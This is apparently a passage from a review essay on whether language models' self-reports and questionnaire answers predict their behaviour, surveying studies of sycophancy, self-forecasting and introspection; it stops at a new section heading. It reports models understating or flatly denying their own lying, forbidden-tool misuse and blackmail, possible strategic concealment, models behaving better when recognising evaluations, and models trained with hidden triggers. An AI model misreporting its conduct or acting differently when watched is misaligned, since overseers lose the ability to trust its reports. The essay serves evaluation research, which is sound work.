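An evaluator can directly score a model's forecast of a particular act. Most researchers have instead given models questionnaires, whose scores mean little until someone compares them with behaviour. To make that comparison, a researcher measures matching behaviour separately and calculates its correlation with the questionnaire scores.

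Questionnaire scores and behaviour can be correlated across different models, across one model's prompts and settings, or across personas (characters that a prompt tells the model to play), and the result means something different in each case. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, models that rated themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks in a card game (a standardised slope of .63). But when a model's neuroticism rating changed from one setting to another, its risk-taking did not change correspondingly. A questionnaire like this might therefore help someone choose between models, but not predict when any of them will be cautious. Even choosing between models this way needs confirmation, because the result was one of eight such comparisons and covered only 11 models.

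Even when a model answers a questionnaire consistently, its answers still need to be compared with its behaviour. Contreras wrote two kinds of item to measure the same tendencies: direct statements, and scenarios with four possible responses. Scores on the direct statements were almost identical from one set of runs to another (correlations of at least .965), but the models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated (average correlation −.07). At least one kind must therefore have measured those tendencies badly.

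This consistency can depend on how researchers ask the questions. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave models questionnaire items one after another in the same conversation, in 250 different orders. Changing the order alone could shift personality scores substantially, and items adapted to language models were no more stable. Contreras avoided this problem by using separate conversations.

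The number of models also limits what a correlation can show. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be statistically significant. Contreras calculates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of .40. By the same calculation, detecting a true correlation of .20 would take nearly 200. In people, broad traits rarely correlate with specific acts more strongly than .20, so a study of 25 models would probably miss a correlation of the size usually found in people. Models from one developer also share training data and methods, so 25 models provide less evidence than 25 unrelated models would.

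### Personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and working towards goals. They measured risk-taking with a card game and social bias with a word-sorting task. To measure honesty, they asked factual questions, half of which included invented names or things. The model rated its confidence when it answered and again when it reviewed the answer. This tests calibration and consistency rather than honesty, because a sincerely overconfident model would do badly without lying.

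They also measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion. The model judged a moral dilemma, then judged it again after the user gave a contrary opinion. The score was how often it switched sides. The dilemmas had no objectively right answer, so some of the switching could reflect open-mindedness.

About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. This is good evidence that findings about human personality don't carry over to these models. It is weaker evidence that the questionnaires can't predict behaviour, since a link that was reliably in the opposite direction would still be useful for prediction. Han and colleagues also produced the variation within each model by using 27 combinations of system prompt,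 randomness setting and repeated run, which may hardly change any disposition the model has.

In a stronger intervention, Han and colleagues used persona prompts that told models to be agreeable, then tested whether they could detect the persona from questionnaire scores or from sycophancy. The coefficient for self-rated agreeableness was 3.95, so each standard deviation increase in the rating multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which leaves the odds almost unchanged. The sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across different wordings of the persona, so the prompt may have had a small effect on behaviour. A persona for self-regulation likewise raised self-rated self-regulation without reliably changing risk-taking.

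An evaluator who checked only the questionnaire would have concluded that the prompts worked. The same could happen with a prompt that tells a model to be humble.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Questionnaires designed for humans might fail to predict what a language model does because they ask about the wrong things. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about what language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers grouped into five scales. To measure behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 together rated all 2,500, but none rated responses from its own developer's models.

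| Scale | Self-reports and people | Self-reports and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user and engages) | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference (stays within the request, withholds judgment) | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses doubtful requests) | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers, preambles and offers) | .40 | .20 | .53 |

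The human ratings contain random error, which limits how well anything can predict them. This limit, called the noise ceiling, was between .55 and .78, depending on the scale. Most correlations between self-reports and human ratings were far below it. The self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable and agreed best with the judges'. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was slightly below the average for all models, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was far below average, and people rated it slightly above.

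Verbosity did best, at about 71 per cent of its noise ceiling. But its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70, and self-rated verbosity hardly correlated with the number of words a model wrote (.12). The scale may reflect how much unrequested material a model adds rather than how much it writes overall.

Writing items about the behaviour of language models was therefore not enough to make the self-reports valid. However, 20 requests may have been too few for the models to show some of the tendencies, and a larger set might reveal links that did not appear here.

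### When the judge is also a language model

If Contreras had used only AI judges, the responsiveness scale would have looked valid. Self-reports correlated at .53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only .18 with human ratings. The difference was statistically significant (p = .04), but Contreras did not correct for testing several scales.

Noise could explain part of the difference, because the judges rated over eight times as many responses as people did. Contreras used a check that allows for this. If a single quality lay behind the self-reports, the judges' ratings and the human ratings, the self-reports should correlate with the human ratings at about .31 (.53 × .59) or higher. The actual correlation was .18, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance.

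A plausible explanation for any real difference is that the judges learned much the same idea of a good assistant as the models they judged. A model could describe itself as fitting that idea, and a judge could then reward signs of it that matter less to people. Length, formatting and enthusiastic punctuation did not explain the link, which was .67 after Contreras controlled for them.

An AI judge may therefore not be independent of the self-report, much like a romantic partner who rates someone's humility. Using several judges and checking that they agree removes their individual quirks but not an error they all share. The judges' ratings did not agree with the self-reports on every scale, though, so an evaluator can't assume that AI judges always rate other models too favorably. To check whether they do, the evaluator needs human ratings of at least some of the same responses.

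AI judges are safer to use when the question is narrow. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, used one only to decide which of two actions a piece of advice recommended. They checked 100 of its decisions by hand and agreed with all of them.

### Subtracting behaviour from self-report

Even with a good measure of behaviour, an evaluator can go wrong by subtracting it from the questionnaire score. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* subtracts 65.6 per cent for altruistic choices from 77.5 per cent for self-reported altruism, describes the difference of 11.9 points as overconfidence, and proposes such gaps as a standard measure of alignment. The self-report figure comes from 15 statements that 24 models rated from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.65, which the study converted to a percentage by subtracting 1 and dividing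 by 6. The figure for choices comes from 17 scenarios with two options, such as keeping $100 or donating it.

The two percentages are on different scales. One statement is about *sometimes* recommending that users give up enjoyable opportunities in order to do more good. A model that strongly agrees scores 100 per cent on that item, although it has claimed to do this only sometimes. The questionnaire also rewards agreement, because only three of the 15 statements are reversed. A model that strongly agreed with all of them would contradict itself and still score 80 per cent, more than the average model did.

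The behaviour percentage depends on the choice of scenarios. Easier scenarios that raised every model's rate by 12 points would have closed the average gap without any change in the models. The scoring is also debatable. In one scenario, the altruistic option is to swim out to a drowning stranger instead of waiting for help, but a caring adviser might well recommend waiting.

The correlation is more informative, because shifting or stretching either measure's scale doesn't change it. It was .36, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.04 to .66. The data therefore fit anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one, and we can't tell from this study whether models with higher self-rated altruism behave more altruistically.

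Other studies make similar subtractions but find gaps in different directions. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire and behaviour. The largest gap was for acting rashly when upset, which models often claimed to do more than they did. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models described themselves as not very impulsive but often recommended impulsive actions. Both findings could be true of the same models, since the studies used different scenarios and scoring.

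Self-reports and behaviour can be compared without conversion if both use the same categories. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and classified 23 habits, such as whether a model asks the user questions before answering, afterwards, both or never. When asked how they typically behave, the models gave answers that matched the most common observed behaviour for only about half of the habits. Some matches would occur by chance, and others because a description of AI systems in general would also fit the model.

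### Asking about the specific behaviour

Rafal Kocielnik and colleagues, including most of the team behind *The Personality Illusion*, later argued that such studies were too hard a test of self-reports. A person's conscientiousness score poorly predicts whether they will go for a run on Tuesday, but asking whether they intend to run is more useful. In people, broad traits rarely correlate with specific acts above about .20, while intentions correlate with the intended acts at about .47.

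*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* used the Theory of Planned Behavior, developed by the psychologist Icek Ajzen. The theory holds that people's intentions depend on their attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have over it, and that intentions then guide what they do. Its questions specify the act and the situation. For example, a model was asked whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it was cautious.

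Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on tasks much like those in the earlier study. Each model answered questions about two policies for each task, such as relying on its own judgment or deferring when uncertain. The table gives the average correlation within each model, across 54 combinations of policy and settings.

| Behaviour | Best Big Five trait, same conversation | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations |
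|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of confidence ("honesty") | .06 | .67 | .53 |
| Giving in to another opinion (sycophancy) | .07 | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | .06 | .22 | .12 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, correlations were .16 to .61 higher for specific questions than for Big Five items. However, this comparison favours the specific questions, because they named a policy and Kocielnik and colleagues measured how well the model followed it, whereas the Big Five items named none. Models also tended to adopt a policy after evaluating it, so the questionnaire acted partly as an instruction.

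That probably explains the result for sycophancy. After answering questions about independent judgment, several models almost never gave in to a contrary opinion later in the same conversation. In a new conversation, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 switched sides in most cases. A safety test that asked about sycophancy and then measured it in the same conversation could therefore make a model look much more independent than it would be with its users.

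Another analysis casts further doubt on the .47. Kocielnik and colleagues compared the two policies under the same settings to test whether a larger difference in stated intention went with a larger difference in behaviour. It did not for sycophancy (−.02). The correlation for the card game rose to .46, which is better evidence that the stated intentions carried information about risk-taking, at least within one conversation.

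The honesty result held up best in separate conversations, but three models account for most of it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations between .86 and .97, while seven of the other eight had correlations of .15 or less. An average of .53 would therefore mislead anyone who applied it to a new model. The behaviour measured was reporting and revising confidence, so the result doesn't show that models can predict whether they will lie.

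A fourth task measured stereotyped associations between words. Models produced more stereotyped associations under the settings where they stated a stronger intention to avoid bias (correlations of −.59 in the same conversation and −.66 in separate ones). A stable negative correlation can still predict behaviour, but an evaluator who took the stated intention at face value would get the direction wrong.

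Personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not reliably improve how well they predicted behavior. When self-reports and behavior were measured in separate conversations, the correlation between them fell from .53 to .38 for honesty and rose only to .09 for sycophancy.

Matching the questions to the behaviour doesn't always help either. Taubenfeld and colleagues rewrote questionnaire statements as claims about the advice a model gives, then built over 2,000 scenarios from those statements. The self-reports of 25 models still predicted their recommendations poorly. The scenarios were dilemmas with a case for either action, which may explain some of the mismatch. For example, a model's report that it favours thinking before acting can be accurate even if it recommends acting quickly when an offer is about to expire.

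### When stated preferences predict behaviour

The best predictions come from questions that closely resemble the behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five models which of two possible donation recipients they preferred, for every pair in a set of 72. Asking the models to rank half the recipients directly gave almost the same order (correlations of .91 to .92). Slama and colleagues then tested behaviour in separate conversations, so the models could not see their earlier answers.

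| Behaviour | How well preferences predicted it |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Correlations of .94 to .98 |
| Advising a user how to divide $100,000 | Correlations of .80 to .91 |
| Refusing to give advice, more often for less-preferred recipients | Correlations of .57 to .83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly when the prize went to a recipient | Two models did slightly better for preferred recipients, one slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference |
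| Completing longer tasks with tools | No effect found |

These correlations compare recipients within each model, so each uses 36 or 72 cases instead of five. An evaluator of honesty or humility could do the same by collecting a model's forecasts for many situations.

The highest correlations are less impressive than they look, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" are nearly the same question. The advice prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to give their own opinion. The refusals are more informative, since a model could refuse without stating a preference. Users might not realise that their chance of getting help depended on which recipient they asked about.

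Preferences made little difference to how well the models worked. Even in the model with the strongest link between preference and reading accuracy, accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most-preferred. Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may outweigh a preference once the model has a task to do. They tested only ten recipients per model on the longer tasks, with five runs of each task, so they could have missed a small effect.

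Decisions that involve several competing aims may also be harder to predict. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' preferences, measured in simple choices, with how the models played strategic games, and found that the preferences did not consistently explain how they played.

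## Testing whether a model's self-description is about that model

A model's accurate forecast of its own behaviour is good evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than a well-informed outsider's. Suppose a model forecasts that it will give in to 30 per cent of users who insist on a wrong answer, and it does. The model may have learned from its training text that chatbots often give in, and based its forecast on that rather than on anything specific to itself. Similarly, good calibration on factual questions may reflect only which questions are hard for everyone.

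Philosophers call such an advantage privileged access. A person or model has it if they can learn something about themselves that an outside observer with the same evidence could not. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues give the example of hunger in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026). You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, but other people have to infer it from your face or what you say.

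### Two definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose counting a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and a causal process links that state to the report. Their definition does not require privileged access.

Comșa and Shanahan's main example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Users set it in the software that runs the model, and it does not appear in the text the model reads. When Comșa and Shanahan set a low temperature and asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate it, the model answered that it was relatively low because its responses had been consistent and focused. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection, since the setting affected the text and the text affected the answer. They reject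 a case in which Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described reading it aloud several times. The model could not have done that, and was probably imitating how human writers describe their work.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He correctly says that he has a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. They therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without the limit on computation, almost nothing would qualify, because an outsider with a copy of the model could run it and observe the result.

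They then tested the temperature example on four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. Each model wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second study, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did when given the same prompt and sentence.

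The first result is more convincing because it shows what the models were responding to. In the second study, accuracy never exceeded chance, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. Temperature is also a poor test of privileged access. It acts only at the last step, when the software picks a word, so the network can infer the temperature only from the words already picked. A model could fail this test and still have access to states that arise inside the network.

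The stricter definition is more useful to an evaluator, because there is no reason to rely on a model's self-description if an outsider can reach the same conclusion just as easily.

### A procedure with controls

*Strangers to Themselves*, by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, tests this through prediction. They measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, had the models forecast that behaviour, and compared the forecasts with others that required no self-knowledge. The 12 model entries were six small or medium-sized models, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were each entered twice, with and without reasoning. The evaluations included tests of factual knowledge, discrimination, lying under pressure, misuse of forbidden tools and blackmail.

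Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an academic subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer when a user insists on a different one. A forecast gives one rate for each condition. Its main score is the correlation between forecast and measured rates across conditions, so a model does well if it correctly forecasts that it gives in more often about law than about chemistry. A model that forecasts the same rate for every condition scores zero. The main score also gives no credit for correctly forecasting only that the model gives in less often overall than its rivals.

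Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 ways of producing these forecasts. Some asked the model about itself, with more or less information. Others used one of these controls:

- The generic-subject control asks the same question about "capable AI agents in general".
- Other models' answers about themselves serve as forecasts for the model under test.
- The average behaviour of the other models serves as a forecast, so nobody asks the model anything.
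- A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the tested model's past results and forecasts the rest.

These correlations also have a noise ceiling, because chance affects the measured rates. With 20 questions and a true rate of 30 per cent, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 10 points. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the ceiling by simulating pairs of repeated measurements and taking the square root of the correlation between them. A correlation of .72, for example, gives a ceiling of about .85. They dropped cases where the correlation was below .5 or the model's behaviour never varied, because a low score there might have meant only that there was nothing to predict.

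### How much there is to know

A model can't show self-knowledge in an evaluation where all models behave alike. Let r be the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and let c be the noise ceiling. Then

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)².

Dividing by c corrects for luck in the measured rates, and squaring turns the correlation into a share of the variation. On the test of factual knowledge, r was .83. If c is .85, the share specific to the model is 1 − (.83/.85)², or about 0.05. Nearly all the reliable variation comes from some subjects being harder than others for every model, so even a perfect self-description could hardly improve on a forecast based on other models' results.

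The share was about 0.10 for reward hacking, which here meant choosing an answer because it earned more points, even though the model had reason to think it was wrong. It was about 0.97 in an evaluation where models played an airline's customer service agent and users pressed them to break the airline's rules. Failure to forecast is in principle much more informative there. But that evaluation had only seven conditions in the final test, and with seven pairs of unrelated numbers, correlations of about .4 in either direction are common by chance.

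The share is also an upper limit on what a model could report, because some of the variation that other models don't explain may be stable but have no describable pattern. The estimate depends on which other models are in the comparison, since adding close relatives of the tested model would make its behaviour look less distinctive.

### What the forecasts tracked

The table gives the average correlation of each kind of forecast with the tested model's behaviour.

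| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | .16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its own past rates | .19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after seeing the same past rates | .28 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test items | .24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact items | .28 |
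| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact items | .35 |
| The average behaviour of the other models | .53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking about the model itself did not. With the exact items, forecasts about AI agents in general were slightly better than forecasts about the model, though the difference (.03) could easily be due to chance.

Comparing the .35 for other models' answers with the .24 for a single model's answers overstates the evidence against self-knowledge, because the .35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes some of the noise in each. A fairer comparison checks each model's answers against its own behaviour and against other models' behaviour. Those correlations were .27 and .25 respectively, a difference of only .02.

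Models did no better when they knew which model they were predicting. In a smaller experiment, Blandfort and Pawar asked six models to predict one another's factual knowledge, identifying each model by name. Every other model predicted Llama 3.3's strong and weak subjects better than Llama 3.3 did.

One analysis found that a model's item-by-item forecasts about itself still added some information after controlling for the average behaviour of other models (a partial correlation of .12). This result is necessary for self-knowledge but doesn't prove it, because a model may notice something about an item that the average of the others misses.

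The larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. In the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their self-reports scored .02 higher than those of the smaller models. The 95 per cent confidence interval, from −.12 to .17, is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

### Flattery and denial

In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap fell to 9 points when they saw the exact items. On the test of factual knowledge, where a high rate is desirable, they forecast higher rates for themselves, so they were not just choosing lower numbers. This pattern resembles the better-than-average effect in people. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

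The generic question removed much of the bias but didn't make individual forecasts more accurate. Across all the evaluations, self-reports from a description were 19 points too low on average, while answers to the generic question were 7 points too low. The generic answers had less bias because more of their errors cancelled out, but the average size of the error was about the same, at 27 points compared with 25 for self-reports. The more flattering self-reports were sometimes more accurate. When models saw the exact prompts that pressed them to lie, they overestimated their own lying by 15 points and that of AI agents in general by 28.

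Part of the failure came from flat denial. In the evaluation of forbidden tools, every model put its rate of misbehavior at zero in every condition. A model can't give that answer when asked which of two situations would make it more likely to misbehave. This paired comparison raised the correlation from 0 to .21 in that evaluation and from .04 to .22 overall. An evaluator who can only ask questions should therefore ask which situations are riskier rather than how often the model misbehaves. The improvement still isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can rank situations by how likely any AI system would be to misbehave in them.

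The models might have known their rates and hidden them. Blandfort and Pawar tried a list experiment with six models and four evaluations, in which a model reports how many of several behaviours it would show without saying which. The resulting forecasts had a correlation of .00 with behaviour (95 per cent confidence interval −.09 to .10). This counts against the simple explanation that models would answer honestly if they could avoid admitting to a specific behaviour. It doesn't rule out concealment, because a model trained to deny bad behaviour might also leave it out of a count. The researchers accept that they cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

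The researchers state other limits. The models may have recognised the public evaluations and behaved unusually well. In the evaluations with tools, the safest large models often did not misbehave, which left nothing to forecast. Models also saw only the opening of a long interaction in those evaluations, so a poor forecast may reflect the difficulty of predicting how it would develop. Three of the 13 results that the researchers had specified in advance did not hold up in the final test, including an apparent self-advantage in two evaluations, which disappeared.

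### Models that predict their own responses

Other research has found signs of privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that it is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but neither universal nor reliable. The best-known evidence comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models about simple properties of responses they had not yet given, such as whether the next number they produced in a sequence would be even, or what the second character of a reply would be. The models had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

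Without special training, models predicted their own responses about as accurately as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on its own past responses, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. To test for privileged access, they trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If both models relied only on the training examples, the second should have predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself. But Llama 3 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model.

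In another experiment, the researchers trained a self-predicting model to behave differently, without telling it about the change. Its predictions shifted towards its new behaviour, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about its old behaviour. However, the method failed on tasks that required long responses, such as writing a story.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) suggests another possible reason for the advantage. Two models may differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, so GPT-4o may imitate Llama poorly even if introspection plays no part. The same study compared models' judgments about language with the probabilities they assigned to sentences. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the study covered 21 models and attributed the match between judgments and probabilities to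 general similarity among models, not to privileged access.

Later attempts have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Training improved their predictions substantially, but each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did. But Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without any special training generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = .021). The tasks included predicting a particular word of an upcoming reply and which side the model would take in a moral dilemma after reasoning about it.

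A model could succeed at these tasks by computing most of the response and then reporting the relevant property. That would still be privileged access, since another model can't run the same computation, but the model wouldn't need to know anything about its character.

### Learned tendencies

Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models can describe their own behaviour, which is closer to character. They trained models to behave in a particular way, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models could then describe the behaviour, for example by saying "The code I write is insecure" (*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*). *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* adds that the models could also report an acquired preference for risk and the hidden triggers for some of their behaviour.

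These reports are about the particular model, because the same model before training would have had no reason to give them. They satisfy the causal definition if the acquired tendency helped cause them. They may not involve privileged access, though, because someone who read the training examples could also conclude that the model writes insecure code. Binder and colleagues would not count such a fact as introspective, since their definition excludes anything a stronger model could work out from the same training data.

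A related experiment makes it less likely that a model's accurate self-description is just a description of AI assistants in general that happens to fit. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes how Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions. The models reported those weights accurately. General knowledge of AI assistants could not have supplied random numbers, so the reports must have depended on what each model had learned. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training rather than observed their decisions as they made them.

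### Injected concepts

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether language models have access to a state that is present as they report on it. Inside a language model, each word produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can find the pattern for a concept such as bread by recording the activations as the model reads the word and subtracting the average for many other words. Lindsey added such patterns to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the models, especially Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, often noticed something unusual and named the concept.

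The prompt is the same whether or not the researcher injects anything, so an observer who reads only the prompt can't tell the two cases apart. Naming the concept is less impressive than noticing the injection, because a model will tend to produce the word "bread" if a researcher adds the pattern for bread late in the network.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Uzay Macar and colleagues) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. Components just after the point of injection react to the disturbance and suppress later components that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely different components. At one injection strength, the model reported 10.8 per cent of the injections and gave no false alarms. When the researchers removed the internal pattern associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3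 per cent. The original model therefore contained more information about the injections than it reported.

Before it learned to act as an assistant, the same model claimed to detect an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. In a different model with public checkpoints, real detection appeared only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour some responses over others. Training on example responses alone did not produce it.

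Injection is artificial, and a model might handle its ordinary states differently. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives some reason to think that how models handle injected states is connected to how they handle ordinary ones. After special training, the components that detected anomalies also helped models report internal signals the models had produced themselves. The study doesn't show whether untrained models have privileged access to their own states.

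### What the injections show

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to have privileged access and also to represent its own internal state as a state, not merely react to it. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever total activity exceeds a threshold. Such a rule would often be right, but it would involve no self-monitoring.

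Singh and colleagues tested whether models were detecting injections specifically or anything unusual. Alongside normal and injected trials, they added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when given a separate answer for manipulation by the prompt, the models could not reliably distinguish it from an injection.

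This is a good reason not to take "I detect an injected thought" literally, but it doesn't remove the evidence for privileged access, because the only unusual thing in an injected trial is inside the network. A person who mistakes a racing heart caused by coffee for anxiety is wrong about the cause but has still noticed something internal. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which may be better at making the distinction.

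Singh and colleagues found a more serious problem with another kind of experiment, in which researchers had shown a model sentences labelled according to its own activations and asked it to label new ones. Simple classifiers that saw only the words, before the network had processed them, did as well as the models or better, so success did not require access to the activations, as it had seemed to. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that the meaning of the sentences no longer predicted them, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have got by always giving the most common label.

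An injected disturbance may also be unusually easy to report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one they had altered. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the altered sentence from the activations. The fully pretrained model was right 89.6 per cent of the time and the classifier 99.1 per cent, where chance is 11.1 per cent. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier reached 37.2 per cent.

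The disturbance therefore leaves a trace that spreads through the network even if the model hasn't learned to monitor it. The model still has to learn to report the trace. Early in training, the classifier was already right 98.3 per cent of the time while the model's answers were at chance. But reporting a trace that is so easy to detect doesn't show that a model can report how it reached a decision. The result was also fragile. The fully pretrained model's accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent when Rubin and colleagues injected a disturbance of the same strength a few layers later.

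Aoki and colleagues tested whether models could use such access to control their activations. Four models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and tried to raise a score that secretly depended on their activations. Some effects were statistically significant, but small and inconsistent between models. In one set of results, the measured activity rose over the session even when the score was random.

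### Private information about being right

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model contains private information about its chance of answering correctly. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations as it read the question or another model's. Across all the questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

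But when they compared their three main models in pairs, both models were right or both were wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions. On those questions, signs that one model will succeed also predict that the other will. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On the factual questions in this group, a model's own activations predicted its success better than another model's did, closing about 5 per cent of the gap between the best outside classifier and a perfect score. They found no such advantage in mathematics.

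A plausible explanation is that models remember different facts, whereas a hard mathematical problem is hard for all of them. The advantage grew in the network's later layers, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving a particular memory.

The advantage is small, and it was found by a classifier, not in the model's own statements. It shows that private information exists, but a model might still be unable to put it into words. The method is still valuable for testing self-reports. When most models behave alike, a score over all cases can hide a little self-knowledge that might show up in the cases where they differ.

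### One response or many situations

The positive and negative results might be compatible. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may have access to a state present while it produces one response, but not to its rate of behaviour across many situations. When a model is about to give an even number, its activations probably already reflect that. Its tendency to give in to users 30 per cent of the time is spread across the whole network and need not be represented as a number anywhere. This would explain why models can sometimes predict a word or notice an injection but describe their general behaviour so badly. It also fits their finding that training on single responses improved predictions of those responses but not forecasts of rates.

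The simple version of this idea does not predict one result in the same study. When models saw the exact items, they forecast their own behaviour on one item at a time instead of having to estimate a rate, and the researchers averaged the forecasts for up to 20 items. If models had good access to their individual responses, averaging should have preserved the advantage, but the advantage was only .02.

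Some of these items required more than access to the model's next response. A model would have to foresee many later steps to forecast an evaluation with tools, and it would also have to know the right answer to forecast its score on a knowledge test. But sycophancy and discrimination involve short exchanges, and the overall self-advantage was still close to zero. The idea may hold only for simple features of the model's next response, or mainly after training. The untrained models in Binder and colleagues' study did no better than guessing, although Naphade and colleagues' results suggest that newer untrained models sometimes do.

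The other half of the idea is also too strong. Models have described tendencies that span many situations, such as writing insecure code or giving a fixed weight to some feature of a choice. But those tendencies came from narrow training in which every example pushed in the same direction, which may have made them much easier to report than the uneven habits a model acquires from ordinary training. A model might be able to report that it takes risks without knowing in which situations it takes more of them.

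A direct test would have each model predict its response to every item in a set and, separately, its rate over the whole set. Other models would make the same predictions about it, and the evaluator would score all the predictions on the items where the models' behaviour differs. If the idea is right, a model should predict its own single responses better than other models do, but should have no such advantage when stating its rate directly. If models do have the advantage for single responses, an evaluator could estimate a model's rate by combining its forecasts for many items. This would save little effort where the evaluator could run the items, but it could help with situations that are too dangerous or expensive to stage.

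## Training models to report on themselves, and measuring them afterwards

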